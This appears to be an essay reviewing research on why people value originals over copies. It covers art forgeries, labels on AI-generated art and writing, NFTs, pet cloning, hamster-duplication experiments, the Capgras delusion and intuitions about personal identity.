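### The same picture under two labels

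In the studies of prices and identity, people mostly responded to stories. Showing people the same picture under different labels tests more directly whether a forgery looks worse to them. Wolz and Carbon, in *What's wrong with an art fake?*, did this with 34 people who had no training in art. They chose one famous and one lesser-known painting each by Leonardo, Dalí, Munch and Van Gogh. Each participant saw small prints of all eight paintings twice, once labelled "original" and once labelled "copy". Wolz and Carbon avoided the word "forgery" so that people would not mark the pictures down for moral reasons. They also told participants that even experts often struggle to tell a master's work from a copyist's.

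The "copy" label lowered every rating except familiarity. People found the pictures less pleasing and less extraordinary, and were less keen to hang them in their living rooms. The largest effects were on ratings of the painting's quality and the artist's talent. The quality ratings covered features such as colour harmony and precision, which were the same under both labels.

People may feel disappointed by a copy and then look for faults to justify the feeling. Or they may have been making a reasonable guess, since a print about the size of a postcard hides a lot of detail, and someone who believes it shows a copyist's painting may expect the brushwork to be worse. Wolz and Carbon also note that participants may have concluded directly that an artist who copies has less talent. This would explain the talent ratings but not the lower ratings for colour.

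Wolz and Carbon did not find that the label had more effect on famous paintings, although they had expected it to because people associate these paintings more strongly with their artists. People who liked to own unusual things tended to mark copies down more. This suggests that people value copies less partly because copies are not unique, although the correlations are uncertain with so few participants.

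A brain-imaging study offers some evidence that people look for faults in paintings they are told are copies. In 2011, Huang and colleagues showed people Rembrandt portraits while scanning their brains, and told them whether each portrait was authentic or a copy. Wolz and Carbon report that the "copy" label produced more activity in the frontopolar cortex, which researchers associate with working memory, and in part of the precuneus, which they associate with higher cognitive functions. Participants also said they had tried to find flaws in the supposed copies.

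This fits Goodman's idea that knowing about a difference changes how people look. It does not show that the participants enjoyed the pictures less, because activity in neither brain region is a measure of pleasure. Their own reports are easier to interpret than the scans.

The study also isn't specifically about forgery. *Revealing Rembrandt* explains that a picture may be inauthentic because a lesser-known contemporary painted it, or because someone made a copy without meaning to deceive. If a painting by an honest pupil also loses value when experts stop attributing it to Rembrandt, deception can't be the only thing wrong with a forgery. *Social reputation influences on liking and willingness-to-pay for artworks* cites evidence that people judge a work differently when they think it is by a prestigious artist rather than one of the artist's students.

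### Money, pleasure and achievement

| What researchers varied or asked about | What people judged |
|---|---|
| Whether a covered-bridge painting was a copy or a coincidence | Value in money |
| How much a sculptor worked by hand | Value in money |
| Whether the artist had painted "Dawn" himself | Whether a duplicate was the same painting |
| Beliefs about Perry's essence in his tapestries | Artistic quality |
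| An "original" or "copy" label on the same picture | Quality, talent, pleasure and wish to own |
| An "authentic" or "copy" label on a Rembrandt portrait | Brain activity and reported search for flaws |

The evidence that copies and forgeries lose monetary value is the strongest, and real sales support it. In 2013, the reverse of a forgery happened when a stall in Central Park sold canvases by the street artist Banksy without saying who had made them. The first sale was two canvases at $30 each, according to Chicago Booth, although each was worth at least $150,000 on the art market. Passers-by could see the pictures but didn't know who had painted them.

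Prices may depend partly on convention. Adler (2023), a law professor, argues that the art market relies on a "norm of authenticity", which she calls artificial and often arbitrary. On this view, an original might be valuable like a banknote, because each buyer expects other people to accept its value, even if nobody believes that it contains an essence. This could explain many of the price estimates in experiments, but not why a label would make a painting's colours seem less harmonious.

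The evidence that forgeries give less pleasure is weaker. Wolz and Carbon found that copies gave less pleasure, but they cite a 2001 study by Leder in which describing Van Gogh paintings as fakes did not make them less pleasant. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect. In *Humans versus AI*, saying that AI had made a picture lowered its judged worth by 0.61 standard deviations but liking by only 0.17. If forgeries are similar, most of their loss in price doesn't come from a loss of pleasure.

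Museum studies also suggest that people can enjoy reproductions. *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* describes one in which visitors to the Metropolitan Museum of Art gave largely similar ratings to original paintings, slides and images on a screen. But a visitor who looks at a slide of a Rembrandt is still judging Rembrandt's work, whereas viewers of a forgery have been crediting the wrong person.

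The results for the covered bridges and the talent ratings both suggest that judged achievement affects a painting's value. Dutton's theory explains both results, as well as why a forgery can lose value even if it is just as pleasant to look at. But it explains less well why people care whether an artist or his assistant made a reproduction, so the artist's personal involvement probably matters too.

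The three kinds of value may also influence one another. A viewer who thinks less of the painter may take less pleasure in the painting, and a buyer who expects less pleasure may offer less money. Researchers could test this by telling people that a painting was a forgery, varying whether the painting kept its price, and measuring all three kinds of value in the same people.

A forgery changes nothing for a viewer who never discovers it. *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* asked 246 people to imagine a similar case, in which they saw a famous painting through a mirror, on a live monitor or as a reproduction, but believed they were looking directly at the original and couldn't tell the difference. A third said the experience would be the same as seeing the original, and 21 per cent said it would be completely worthless. The second group seem to have cared about actually being in front of the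 painting, whether or not they would ever know. They can't have meant that the experience would feel worthless at the time, since they were imagining that they believed the painting was real.

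## Does the preference hold for digital files and machine-made art?

Downloading a digital picture makes a copy that matches the source bit for bit, and neither file has a better claim to be the original object. Hood and Bloom needed a conjuror's cabinet to persuade children that a machine could make a perfect duplicate, whereas forwarding a photo makes one. Doubts about the copy's quality should therefore matter much less for digital pictures. The thought that somebody once touched the original should also matter much less, because there is no canvas to touch.

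Pictures made by artificial intelligence (AI) allow a different test. An experimenter can show two people the same picture, and tell one that a person made it and the other that AI did. This can show whether people care who made something when it looks the same either way. It can't show directly that they prefer originals, because neither viewer is choosing between an original and a duplicate.

### The same picture with a different label

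This research starts with two papers from 2023. In the first study of *Humans versus AI*, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues used 30 paintings, all generated by AI on the website ArtBreeder. For each participant, the researchers randomly labeled each painting "human-created" or "AI-created". The 149 participants rated the paintings from 1 to 5 on four questions.

Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, did much the same with 119 people and 28 images. More than 70 per cent of participants said they couldn't have told the two groups of images apart without the labels. The table gives the advantage of the "human" label in standard deviations. The calculation differs between the two papers, so comparing figures within a column is safer than comparing them across columns.

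| What people judged | *Humans versus AI* | Horton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | not asked |
| Emotion | not asked | 0.27 |
| Profundity | 0.47 | not asked |
| Skill | not asked | 0.48 |
| Price | 0.61 | 0.57 |

In both experiments, the label affected price far more than liking. But each participant saw both labels, which encourages comparison and makes the experiment's purpose easy to guess. Horton and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 415 people, none of whom saw both labels. Some saw the images without labels, some saw "AI-made" on every image, and some learned only that AI had made a few of them. The AI label still lowered ratings of price and skill, and made people less likely to call an image art. It no longer had a significant effect on ratings such as colourfulness and complexity.

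In a third experiment, 405 people read that the pictures were physical paintings for sale at a private gallery. They still thought a painting was worth less if AI had made it, so the lower prices don't just reflect an assumption that AI art is digital.

### Meaning, effort and liking

Later evidence shows a similar ranking. In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis of dozens of results, de Rooij (2025) found that knowing AI was involved had a moderate negative effect on judgments of meaning and a small one on feelings such as liking. It also had a small effect on how people perceived basic features, though only six studies had measured this. According to Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, these features included colour, much as the label "copy" had lowered ratings of colour harmony in famous paintings. De Rooij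 could not fully explain the variation between studies by the participants' age, the style of the art or the setting.

Some of the penalty may be a reasonable inference. In another experiment by Horton and colleagues, 789 people estimated that a painting had taken less time to make if the label credited AI, and image generators do work faster than painters. Anyone can also generate more pictures of the same sort, which is a good reason to expect a low price. It is harder to explain in this way why people like the picture less, because they can already see it and the label adds no information about how it looks.

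Effort may nevertheless influence liking. In their second study, Bellaiche and colleagues had 148 people also rate each picture's effort, emotional effect, personal meaning and story. Overall, people liked pictures more under the "human" label. But when the researchers compared pictures with similar ratings on these qualities, people liked the "AI" ones slightly more, unless they thought a picture had taken a lot of effort. The "AI" label may therefore lower liking mainly by making a picture seem less meaningful or less laborious. The ratings can't establish this, though, because liking a picture may lead someone to credit it with more effort.

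Experiments on writing are better than experiments on pictures for testing whether the maker matters apart from touch. Viewers who believe a person made a picture may imagine a hand on the canvas, but few readers imagine that an author touched the words on their screen. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it, and the difference was linked to how authentic the writing seemed. The penalty persisted despite several attempts to reduce it.

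In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) tested how people and AI models judged passages by Queneau and versions of them by the language model GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. The 556 human participants favoured whatever carried the human label by 13.7 percentage points, and the thirteen AI models did so by 34.3 points. Haverals suggests that the models learned this bias from people during training, which would mean that an evaluator can acquire the preference by learning what people tend to approve of.

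People may also be favouring human-made work more than they are marking down machine-made work. MIT Sloan describes a study by Yunhao Zhang and a colleague in which people favoured content they knew was made by humans but showed no aversion to AI content. In experiments by Horton and colleagues, people rated a painting labelled as human-made more highly when it came after one labelled as AI-made than when it came after another labelled as human-made. Seeing machine-made art seems to have made the human contribution more noticeable.

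### What people pay

Most of these prices are guesses about what a picture is worth. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether people would give up less of their own money and time for writing they thought was AI-generated. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to 654 Americans. Half believed that Brown had written it, and half read that ChatGPT had. The story broke off before the end. They then asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text for it. A randomly chosen price determined whether readers got the ending, so understating their offer could not help them and might lose them the ending.

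Readers who thought AI had written the story rated its quality 0.28 standard deviations lower. But their average offer differed by only 0.2 cents, and the time they would work by 0.04 minutes. About 37 per cent of all participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made no significant difference even to their offers. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys such as *Struggle Premium* (2026), in which 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

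The experiment doesn't show that art buyers are indifferent to who made a work. Someone halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. The readers were also paying a few cents to read something once, whereas a collector buys a picture to keep and show to other people.

Art evidently doesn't need a human maker to sell for a high price. In November 2024, a portrait of Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold for $1.08 million, according to Columbia Business School. A Christie's auction of AI art in early 2025 raised more than $700,000 and beat its estimates, as Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports. But buyers may have been paying for early examples of a new kind of art, and later robot portraits probably won't sell for as much.

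### Whether the penalty is shrinking

De Rooij found a weaker bias against AI art among younger people, and suggested to Dolan that resistance to it may pass, as resistance to photography did. The age difference is only indirect evidence for this. Each generation may be more accepting than the last, or people may become more hostile to machine-made art as they get older.

Most of the evidence is also from before 2025. De Rooij's meta-analysis covers experiments published up to September 2024. Raj and colleagues ran theirs between March 2023 and June 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The penalty lasted through that period, but image and text generators have improved greatly since. Comparing effect sizes across papers doesn't help much in judging whether the penalty is shrinking, because one paper used abstract paintings and another a short story. To find out,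 researchers would have to show the same works and labels to new participants every year. De Rooij also found a stronger bias online than in laboratories and galleries, so the many online experiments may overstate the bias people show in front of a picture.

### When nobody supplies a label

Outside experiments, people often have to guess who made a picture. In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI, and asked readers which were made by humans. The median reader got 60 per cent right. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 9,152 readers who had also named a favourite. These readers judged their favourite to be human-made 77 per cent of the time, while other readers judged the same pictures to be human-made 55 per cent of the time. All 50 pictures, including those made by AI, were more often judged human-made by the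 readers who had chosen them as favourites. Even among the readers most opposed to AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-made favourite.

These readers may have enjoyed a picture more because they thought a person had made it, or they may have concluded that a person had made it because they enjoyed it. They named their favourites after judging all the pictures, so the first explanation is possible. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing its author. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human had written it. This fits the second explanation better, although people could have formed a guess while reading.

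If people treat beauty as a sign of a human maker, they may treat an AI label as a sign of poor quality. Part of the penalty for AI-labeled work would then come from a mistaken expectation about its quality rather than a special concern for who made it. People often like machine-made work before they know a machine made it. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes research in which listeners enjoyed AI music, and even preferred it, until they learned its source.

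### Tokens for files that anyone can copy

A non-fungible token, or NFT, is a unique record on a blockchain, a ledger kept by many computers. The record shows which account owns the token and points to a file, often a picture. Other people can usually download the picture for free. In 2021, Christie's sold a token for a digital collage by the artist Beeple for $69 million.

Adler (2023), in *Artificial Authenticity*, explains the prices of non-fungible tokens by comparing them with prices in the art market. She argues that visual artists earn most of their income from originals and that copies of their work have almost no market value. They therefore don't need legal protection from cheap copies to earn a living, contrary to the premise of copyright law. A convention she calls the norm of authenticity protects the price of an original by tying a work's value to the artist's identity, which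 keeps the real work scarce however many copies exist. A token gives the same scarcity to a file that has no physical original.

Adler's best example is a perfect duplicate of a neon sculpture by Glenn Ligon that spells out "America". In 2011, the Whitney Museum in New York wanted to show the sculpture, but Tate Modern in London owned it and had set it up for British voltage. Ligon suggested asking the Brooklyn company that had made it to make another. The Whitney displayed the new one as a loan from the Tate, labeled "exhibition copy" in the wall text, and the Tate took its own down until the show closed.

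The same workshop made both signs to Ligon's design, so neither his touch nor his skill distinguishes them. Yet Adler says that a copy ordered from the workshop would be worth only as much as a neon sign, while another work by Ligon sold for nearly $4 million. The difference in value depends on which object the artist and the museums recognise as the work.

A market can make one of two identical files scarce by recording a token for it on a ledger, but scarcity doesn't fully explain why anyone wants that file. A ledger can also record a token for a stranger's holiday photo, and few people would bid for it. Buyers seem to care whose work the token represents, so the market depends partly on an interest in the maker.

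Token prices fell steeply in 2022. The files hadn't changed, which fits the idea that many buyers had been relying on one another's expectations. But the fall doesn't show that nobody valued a token for its own sake. Speculators may have left while collectors stayed, and the cryptocurrencies used to buy tokens lost value at the same time. A recovery would be just as ambiguous, since new speculation could cause it. Asking people to bid for tokens they could never resell, as Newman and Bloom did with celebrities' sweaters, would be more informative.

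### Physical and digital versions

People also tend to value digital things less than physical ones. In experiments published in 2018, Özgün Atasoy and Carey Morewedge found that people would pay more for physical souvenir photographs, books and films than for digital versions. A paperback and an e-book are both copies, so this isn't a preference for originals. Atasoy and Morewedge attribute the difference to a weaker feeling of ownership over digital goods. If they are right, a token may appeal to some buyers because it helps them feel that a file is theirs.

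### The maker, ownership and scarcity

Contagion can't easily explain why readers rate a story on a screen lower when they learn that AI wrote it. This finding lends the most support to the idea that people care about the maker. If people judge a work partly as a performance, an AI label should lower their estimates of skill and meaning more than their liking, and it does. Tokens add evidence that ownership and scarcity can support a price without a physical original, although because buyers can resell them, it's hard to tell how much they value either for its own sake.

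However, an AI label removes the human maker and also introduces a technology that some people object to. Among the readers who told Abel and Johnson that they would pay more for human writing, 64 per cent mentioned writers' livelihoods and about a third mentioned ethical or environmental concerns. More than 6,000 artists protested against the Christie's auction because developers had trained the AI models on copyrighted images without consent. An experimenter could reduce this problem by telling some participants that the AI had been trained only on work by artists who agreed to it. If the penalty stayed the same size, it would be less likely to come from disapproval of the training and more likely to come from a preference for human makers.

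## Is a cloned pet the same pet?

A cloned pet is a new animal with nearly all of the old pet's DNA but none of its memories, like an identical twin born years later. The American company Viagen Pets charges $50,000 to clone a cat or dog, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Growing Market for Pet Longevity, Cloning and Cryonics* (2026). Hood and Bloom's copying machine was supposed to make exact copies, but cloning doesn't.

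### How to clone a cat

To clone a pet, a vet takes a small piece of skin from the animal, which may be alive or recently dead. A laboratory grows cells from the skin and can freeze them until the owner is ready. A technician takes an egg cell from another animal of the same species and removes the nucleus, which contains most of the egg's DNA. The technician replaces it with the nucleus of one of the pet's cells. An electric pulse starts the egg dividing, as fertilisation normally would. The laboratory puts the embryo into a surrogate mother, who gives birth to the clone if the pregnancy succeeds.

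Researchers at Texas A&M University cloned the first pet in this way, although they used an ovarian cell instead of a skin cell. The kitten, born in December 2001, was named CC, short for "copy cat", according to HeraldNet's *Scientists copy a cat, but miss a few marks*. Her DNA came from a calico cat named Rainbow, and another cat, Allie, carried her, according to Texas A&M University's *CVM Researchers First to Clone Cat*. The team's first attempt had produced 82 cloned embryos but only one pregnancy, which failed. The second attempt used five embryos and produced CC.

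CC differed from Rainbow from the beginning. The egg came from another cat and kept its mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, after its nucleus was removed. Mitochondria carry a small amount of their own DNA, so a clone usually has the egg donor's mitochondrial DNA instead of the pet's. An owner would probably never notice this. A clone also develops in a different womb and grows up at a different time, often with different companions. It can't remember the old pet's life because cloning copies DNA, not the memories stored in an animal's brain.

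CC didn't look like Rainbow. Rainbow was a calico, with orange, black and white patches, but CC was a grey tabby and white. The University of Utah explains that a gene for black or orange fur is on the X chromosome, and that Rainbow had the black version on one X and the orange version on the other. Early in a female cat's development, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random. Its descendants keep the same one off, which produces patches of different colours. CC was cloned from a single cell of Rainbow's in which the X with the orange version was off. It stayed off as CC grew, so she had no orange fur.

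Carr (2014), in *Rainbow & "cc", the world's first cloned cat*, has a slightly different explanation for the difference: random switching and the random movement of pigment cells. But if the switching had started afresh in CC, she would probably have had orange patches somewhere, so Utah's account better explains why she had none. Carr adds that both cats had roughly the same amount and pattern of white fur. A calico is an extreme case, and the clone of a plain black cat should look more like the original.

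### Disappointment with a clone

A clone is not a perfect duplicate. An owner may be disappointed because the clone is less affectionate than the original pet or has different markings, so the disappointment does not by itself show that the owner prefers an original to an exact copy.

Contentment with a clone is just as hard to interpret. Most people who consider buying one have lost their pet or expect to lose it soon, so they can't keep the original and must choose between a clone, an unrelated animal and no animal. Park and Royal (2020), in *A National Survey of Companion Animal Owners' Self-Reported Methods of Coping*, surveyed 340 American owners who had had a pet put down, and 32.1 per cent said adopting a new one had helped them find comfort. Someone who pays for a clone instead evidently values its resemblance or genetic connection to the old pet, but might still have refused to exchange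 the living pet for it.

### What owners are paying for

Companies often sell clones as though the original could come back. Собака.ru's *Им нужен не похожий, а именно этот!* ("They don't need a similar one, they need this very one!") reports that firms in Russia use slogans such as "Your pet can stay with you forever" and charge up to $100,000. One of the firms, KrioRus, told the magazine that about 20 clones had been born through its service, which sends cells to a partner laboratory in China. If customers want the original animal, as the article's title claims, cloning can't give it to them.

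Scientists and philosophers have long warned owners that cloning does not bring back the same pet. When CC was born, a geneticist at UC Davis who had confirmed that her DNA matched Rainbow's called cloning "a means of reproduction, not resurrection". In Mail.ru's *Хвостатый за 14 лямов*, Viktor Pogrebnyak, who runs a biotechnology company, makes the same objection to advertisements that promise resurrection. In Focus.ua's *Любимый питомец или злой двойник*, a summary of IFLScience's *So You've Decided To Clone Your Pet For $50,000* (2026), the philosopher Josh Milburn says that the clone is a different dog or cat and is unlikely to have the same temperament, even if it looks the same.

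Some buyers may think of DNA as the essence of their individual pet. To them, a clone would have the same essence, and differences in coat or character could seem superficial. Other buyers may know that the clone will be a different animal and want one as similar as possible. Both groups would pay the same price, so sales figures can't show how many people believe that cloning brings a pet back.

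In Scientific American's *Would Your Clone Have Its Own Soul*, a psychologist who clearly belongs to the second group writes that he doesn't believe in souls or spiritual essences and that his own clone wouldn't really be him. Yet he would clone his dead dog, Kit, "in a heartbeat" if it were safe and he had the money. He makes no obvious mistake about what cloning does. Lori Kogan, who studies relationships between people and animals at Colorado State University, doesn't object to cloning either. She notes that people who lose a pet have no equivalent of a funeral or time off work, and asks, if a clone brings someone peace, "who are we to judge?"

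News reports cover failed cloning attempts more than how owners get on with their clones. Mail.ru describes a Canadian woman who got kittens only after several failures, and a vet in Singapore whose first cloned puppy died at four days old. An American dog owner went to court, accusing a company of making extra clones of her chihuahua, Miracle Milly, and misusing its cells. These complaints concern the procedure and the company's conduct, not whether the clone felt like the old pet. CC is no help here either, because Rainbow was a laboratory cat, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *First Cloned Pet Turns 10*, so CC did not replace anybody's lost pet.

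Focus.ua also mentions a 2025 poll in which 59 per cent of respondents considered animal cloning morally wrong and 34 per cent considered it acceptable. The opponents may object to what surrogate mothers go through, or to the many failed attempts (Focus.ua puts the success rate between 0.1 and 16 per cent). They can hold either objection without believing that each animal has an essence no laboratory can copy.

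### The duplicated hamster

A better test would use an animal that seemed to match the original exactly. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012) used a version of the copying machine to make it seem that they had duplicated a live hamster. Hood says in HuffPost that the idea came from *The Prestige*, a novel in which a magician acquires a machine that duplicates him.

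Children aged five and six first watched the machine apparently copy toys. An experimenter then showed them a hamster and told them that it had a marble in its stomach, a blue heart and a broken back tooth. None of these could be seen, so the children had to judge the second hamster's body, like its mind, without checking it. To give the hamster memories, the experimenter whispered the child's name in its ear and showed it a picture the child had drawn, and the child tickled it. The machine buzzed, and the doors opened on two hamsters, which were really siblings. The experimenter asked about each hamster in turn whether it had the marble, the blue heart and the broken tooth, and whether it remembered the name, the picture and the tickling.

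In the first study, children thought the second hamster had more of the original's physical properties than its memories. They might have thought that no machine could copy a record of past events, so the second study compared the hamster with a digital camera. The children thought the hamster's memories were less likely to be copied than the events the camera had captured. According to Hood and colleagues, the third and fourth studies ruled out simpler explanations for these results. In the fifth study, giving the original hamster a name made children even less likely to think that its memories had been copied.

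Across the five studies, a third of the children said that the machine had failed and that the second hamster had none of the original's properties. Scientific American's *Children's Intuitions on Mind-Body Dualism Emerge Early* reports that about half the children doubted that the two hamsters shared memories, rising to about 70 per cent when the original was called Dax. It is unclear whether that half includes the third who thought the machine had failed. If it does, only about one child in six accepted the copied body but rejected the copied memories.

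Hood and colleagues conclude only that the results are consistent with young children thinking that some mental properties are distinct from physical ones. Children could think this without believing in souls. A child may say that the second hamster doesn't remember the tickling because nobody ever tickled it. We don't usually say that an animal remembers something that never happened to it, even if its brain is in the same state as that of an animal that does remember it. The comparison with a camera doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because a camera can contain a photograph that another camera took.

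The name may have worked by making the original seem more like a particular individual, as Hood suggests. Pets nearly always have names, so this result may be the most relevant to owners. But the children were asked only what each hamster was like, not which one they would rather keep. A child could believe that a copy of her hamster did not remember her and still be happy to take it home.

### Adults and an exact copy

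Many adults give answers similar to those of five-year-olds, even though they know more about what the brain does. In *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, Forstmann and Burgmer (2015) asked 98 people to imagine a machine that copied a laboratory hamster, Jimmy, molecule by molecule. The participants read that the copy, Bert, was 100 per cent identical. They rated whether each hamster had six physical properties, such as a limp and a scar, and six mental ones, such as a fear of a cruel intern and a vivid memory of his sister. Forstmann and Burgmer repeated the experiment with unnamed hamsters, and then with either a human scientist or a robot. The table shows the average ratings for the copies, from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). For the robot, the "mental" properties were features of its programming.

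| What the machine copied | Physical properties | Mental properties |
|---|---|---|
| Hamster with a name | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Hamster without a name | 5.63 | 4.45 |
| Human scientist | 6.26 | 4.92 |
| Robot | 5.93 | 5.94 |

People expected a copied robot to keep its programming as well as its body, so they didn't simply give lower ratings to anything complicated in a copy. Some of Jimmy's mental properties weren't memories, so the meaning of "remember" can't easily explain the whole gap. But for the human scientist, people thought the process had somewhat changed the original's mind too, which accounts for part of the gap in the table.

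Forstmann and Burgmer conclude that the difference does not depend on names. It remained without them, but was 1.2 points instead of 1.9. They tested the versions with and without names in separate experiments, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

Although the instructions described Bert as identical to Jimmy, only about 30 per cent of those who read about the pair gave both the same physical score, which shows how common doubts about a copy can be. Even the people who gave equal physical scores rated Bert's mental properties about 1.2 points lower than Jimmy's, so doubts about the machine don't fully explain the result.

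In another experiment, 73 people had to remember a code while they judged the hamsters. The gap between the copy's physical and mental ratings was 1.77 points for those with a difficult code and 0.90 for those with "1234567". Forstmann and Burgmer think adults intuitively separate mind from body and need some effort to correct that intuition. On this view, an owner might know that memories depend on the brain and still feel that a perfect copy of her dog wouldn't know her.

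In their last two experiments, Forstmann and Burgmer varied whether a machine rebuilt a living being from its original molecules or from new ones. People separated mind from body significantly less when the molecules were original. The origin of the molecules should not have mattered if people thought that memories depended only on how the brain was arranged, because one water molecule is just like another. Forstmann and Burgmer attribute the result to essentialist beliefs about the mind. But people may instead have thought that an animal rebuilt from its own molecules was the same animal, and would therefore remember its life.

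## What happens when a loved person or companion seems to have been replaced?

In the Capgras delusion, named after the French psychiatrist Joseph Capgras, a patient believes that an identical or nearly identical impostor has replaced somebody close to them, usually a partner or another relative. Some users of AI companions, chatbots designed for long-term friendship or romance, have experienced something like the reverse. After a software update, their chatbot kept its name but no longer behaved like the character they knew.

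### The Capgras delusion

*Capgras syndrome and poor facial emotion recognition* (Zrelli, Bergaoui and colleagues, 2022) describes a 46-year-old woman who entered hospital in February 2021 with incoherent speech. Her illness had begun three years earlier with worries about her health. A week before admission, she had threatened her husband with a knife. She was convinced that her daughters were dead and that "clowns" had replaced them (the doctors may have meant "clones"). She also smelled things that weren't there and had false bodily sensations. Laboratory tests and a brain scan found nothing abnormal. She scored 30 out of 40 on a test of recognising facial emotions.

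The children in the copying-machine experiments believed they were choosing between an original and a copy, whereas she took her real daughters for substitutes.

### A familiar face without the feeling

Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young published the leading explanation of the Capgras delusion in 1990. Most people sweat slightly more when they see a familiar face than when they see a stranger's, which researchers can detect because sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. People with prosopagnosia can't tell whose face they are looking at, yet some still respond this way to faces they know. As *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* explains, Ellis and Young proposed that Capgras patients have the opposite problem. In their account, a patient sees a man who looks exactly like her husband, but she doesn't have the usual emotional response to him, so he seems unfamiliar.

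The patient then has to make sense of the experience. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* quotes Ellis and Young, who thought that patients settle on "an imposter, a dummy, a robot, or whatever extant technology may suggest".

This theory predicts that Capgras patients should respond no more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. Ellis and colleagues confirmed the prediction with skin-conductance measurements in 1997, according to *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*. Predicting the result supports the theory more than explaining it afterwards would have, but the evidence is limited. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* notes that it comes from a handful of case studies. It also isn't clear whether the emotional system itself is damaged or has only lost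 its connection to the visual areas that recognise faces.

A more basic objection is that a missing feeling doesn't have to lead to a belief in impostors. A woman who felt nothing when she saw her husband could conclude that she was ill, or that she no longer loved him. Two-factor theories therefore add a second problem in how the patient evaluates beliefs. The missing feeling explains why the idea of an impostor occurs to her, and poor evaluation explains why she accepts it and keeps believing it when everybody tells her it is false. Other researchers emphasise the mismatch between the response a patient's brain expects and the one it gets. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* argues that the two approaches are compatible.

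Patients sometimes have the Capgras delusion about pets or possessions. *Capgras delusion for animals and inanimate objects in Parkinson's Disease* reports one such case and cites earlier ones. An explanation based on faces does not easily account for these cases, because the brain processes faces partly through a specialised network. A patient who thinks somebody has swapped a household object may lack the usual feeling of familiarity towards things in general, or may have a different disorder that leads to a similar belief.

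### Tracking an individual

The delusion shows that people can recognise someone's appearance without accepting that they are looking at that person. *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* describes such cases using mental files, each holding what someone knows about one individual. On this account, a patient sees a woman who matches everything in his file on his wife but doesn't connect her with the file. An emotional response may normally help people make that connection.

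Healthy people also keep track of individuals by more than their looks. Newman, Blok and Rips (2006) argue in *Beliefs in afterlife as a by-product of persistence judgments* that people follow even a cup or a car over time by attending to its causal history, and that they may assume hidden mechanisms when they do.

However, the delusion is weak evidence about what people ordinarily value, because it is rare and occurs in people with brain damage or psychiatric illness. The patient also believes that a stranger is pretending to be her husband and that her real husband is missing or dead. Anyone who believed this would be frightened, even someone who would happily accept a perfect copy of him.

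### Memory, personality and pain

Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, describe a real impostor, Arnaud du Tilh, who lived for three years in sixteenth-century France as Martin Guerre, with Guerre's wife and children. When the real Guerre came home from war, the court sentenced du Tilh to death. Nobody had to decide what made someone Martin Guerre, because du Tilh had only pretended to have Guerre's past. Psychologists have invented harder cases, in which a person's body, brain and memories are separated.

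*How Many of Us are There?*, by Tierney, Howard and colleagues, describes a study by Lance Rips and colleagues in which people read that the brain of a man named Jack was now in a robot. They tended to say that the robot was still Jack only if the brain had kept his memories.

Nichols and Bruno, in *Intuitions about personal identity*, found that people's judgments about whether someone remains the same person depend on how the question is framed. When asked what a future person would need to be the same person as them, over 70 per cent of participants mentioned something psychological, such as memory or personality. Over 80 per cent denied that a future person with none of their memories could be them. In another version, people imagined that an operation would permanently erase their thoughts, memories and personality, and that doctors would then give them painful injections. These participants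 overwhelmingly agreed with the statement "you will feel the pain".

Some of this conflict may come from the ambiguity of "same person". We say that a man isn't the same person since the war, but we still mean one man throughout. *One—But Not the Same* argues that this ambiguity matters for experiments such as Nichols and Bruno's, and *Folk concepts of person and identity* questions whether such experiments adequately separate numerical from qualitative identity. Someone who denies that the robot is Jack may mean only that it is no longer like him. The question about pain is less ambiguous, since merely resembling a patient wouldn't make anyone feel his injections. But it addresses the patient as "you" after the operation, which partly assumes the answer.

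Tierney and colleagues tested indirectly how beliefs about identity affect people's judgments. They told some people that a person's core identity changes a lot over time, and others that it stays much the same. In one study, 182 people judged how much punishment they would deserve for cheating in an exam. When the cheating had happened a year earlier, those who had read that identity changes thought they deserved less punishment than those who had read that it stays the same. In another, 132 people imagined having a root canal in a week or a year, and what they had read about identity made no significant difference to their anxiety. People may consider whether their traits have persisted when they assign blame, but expect to feel future pain as long as they are still the same individual.

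### Would a perfect copy of you be you?

These stories have only one candidate for the original person, but De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, asked 350 people to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of their body and brain, and to say who was "you": the original, the copy, both or neither. When the original stayed alive and the story described the copy only from the outside, 87 per cent chose the original, 13 per cent chose both, and nobody chose the copy alone.

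In another version, the scientists killed the original before the copy woke up. Only 11 per cent of people then identified with the copy, and 13 per cent with both. Three-quarters still said they were the dead original or neither. A perfect copy of someone's brain would have all their memories, so most of these people must have required more than matching memories to identify with a copy.

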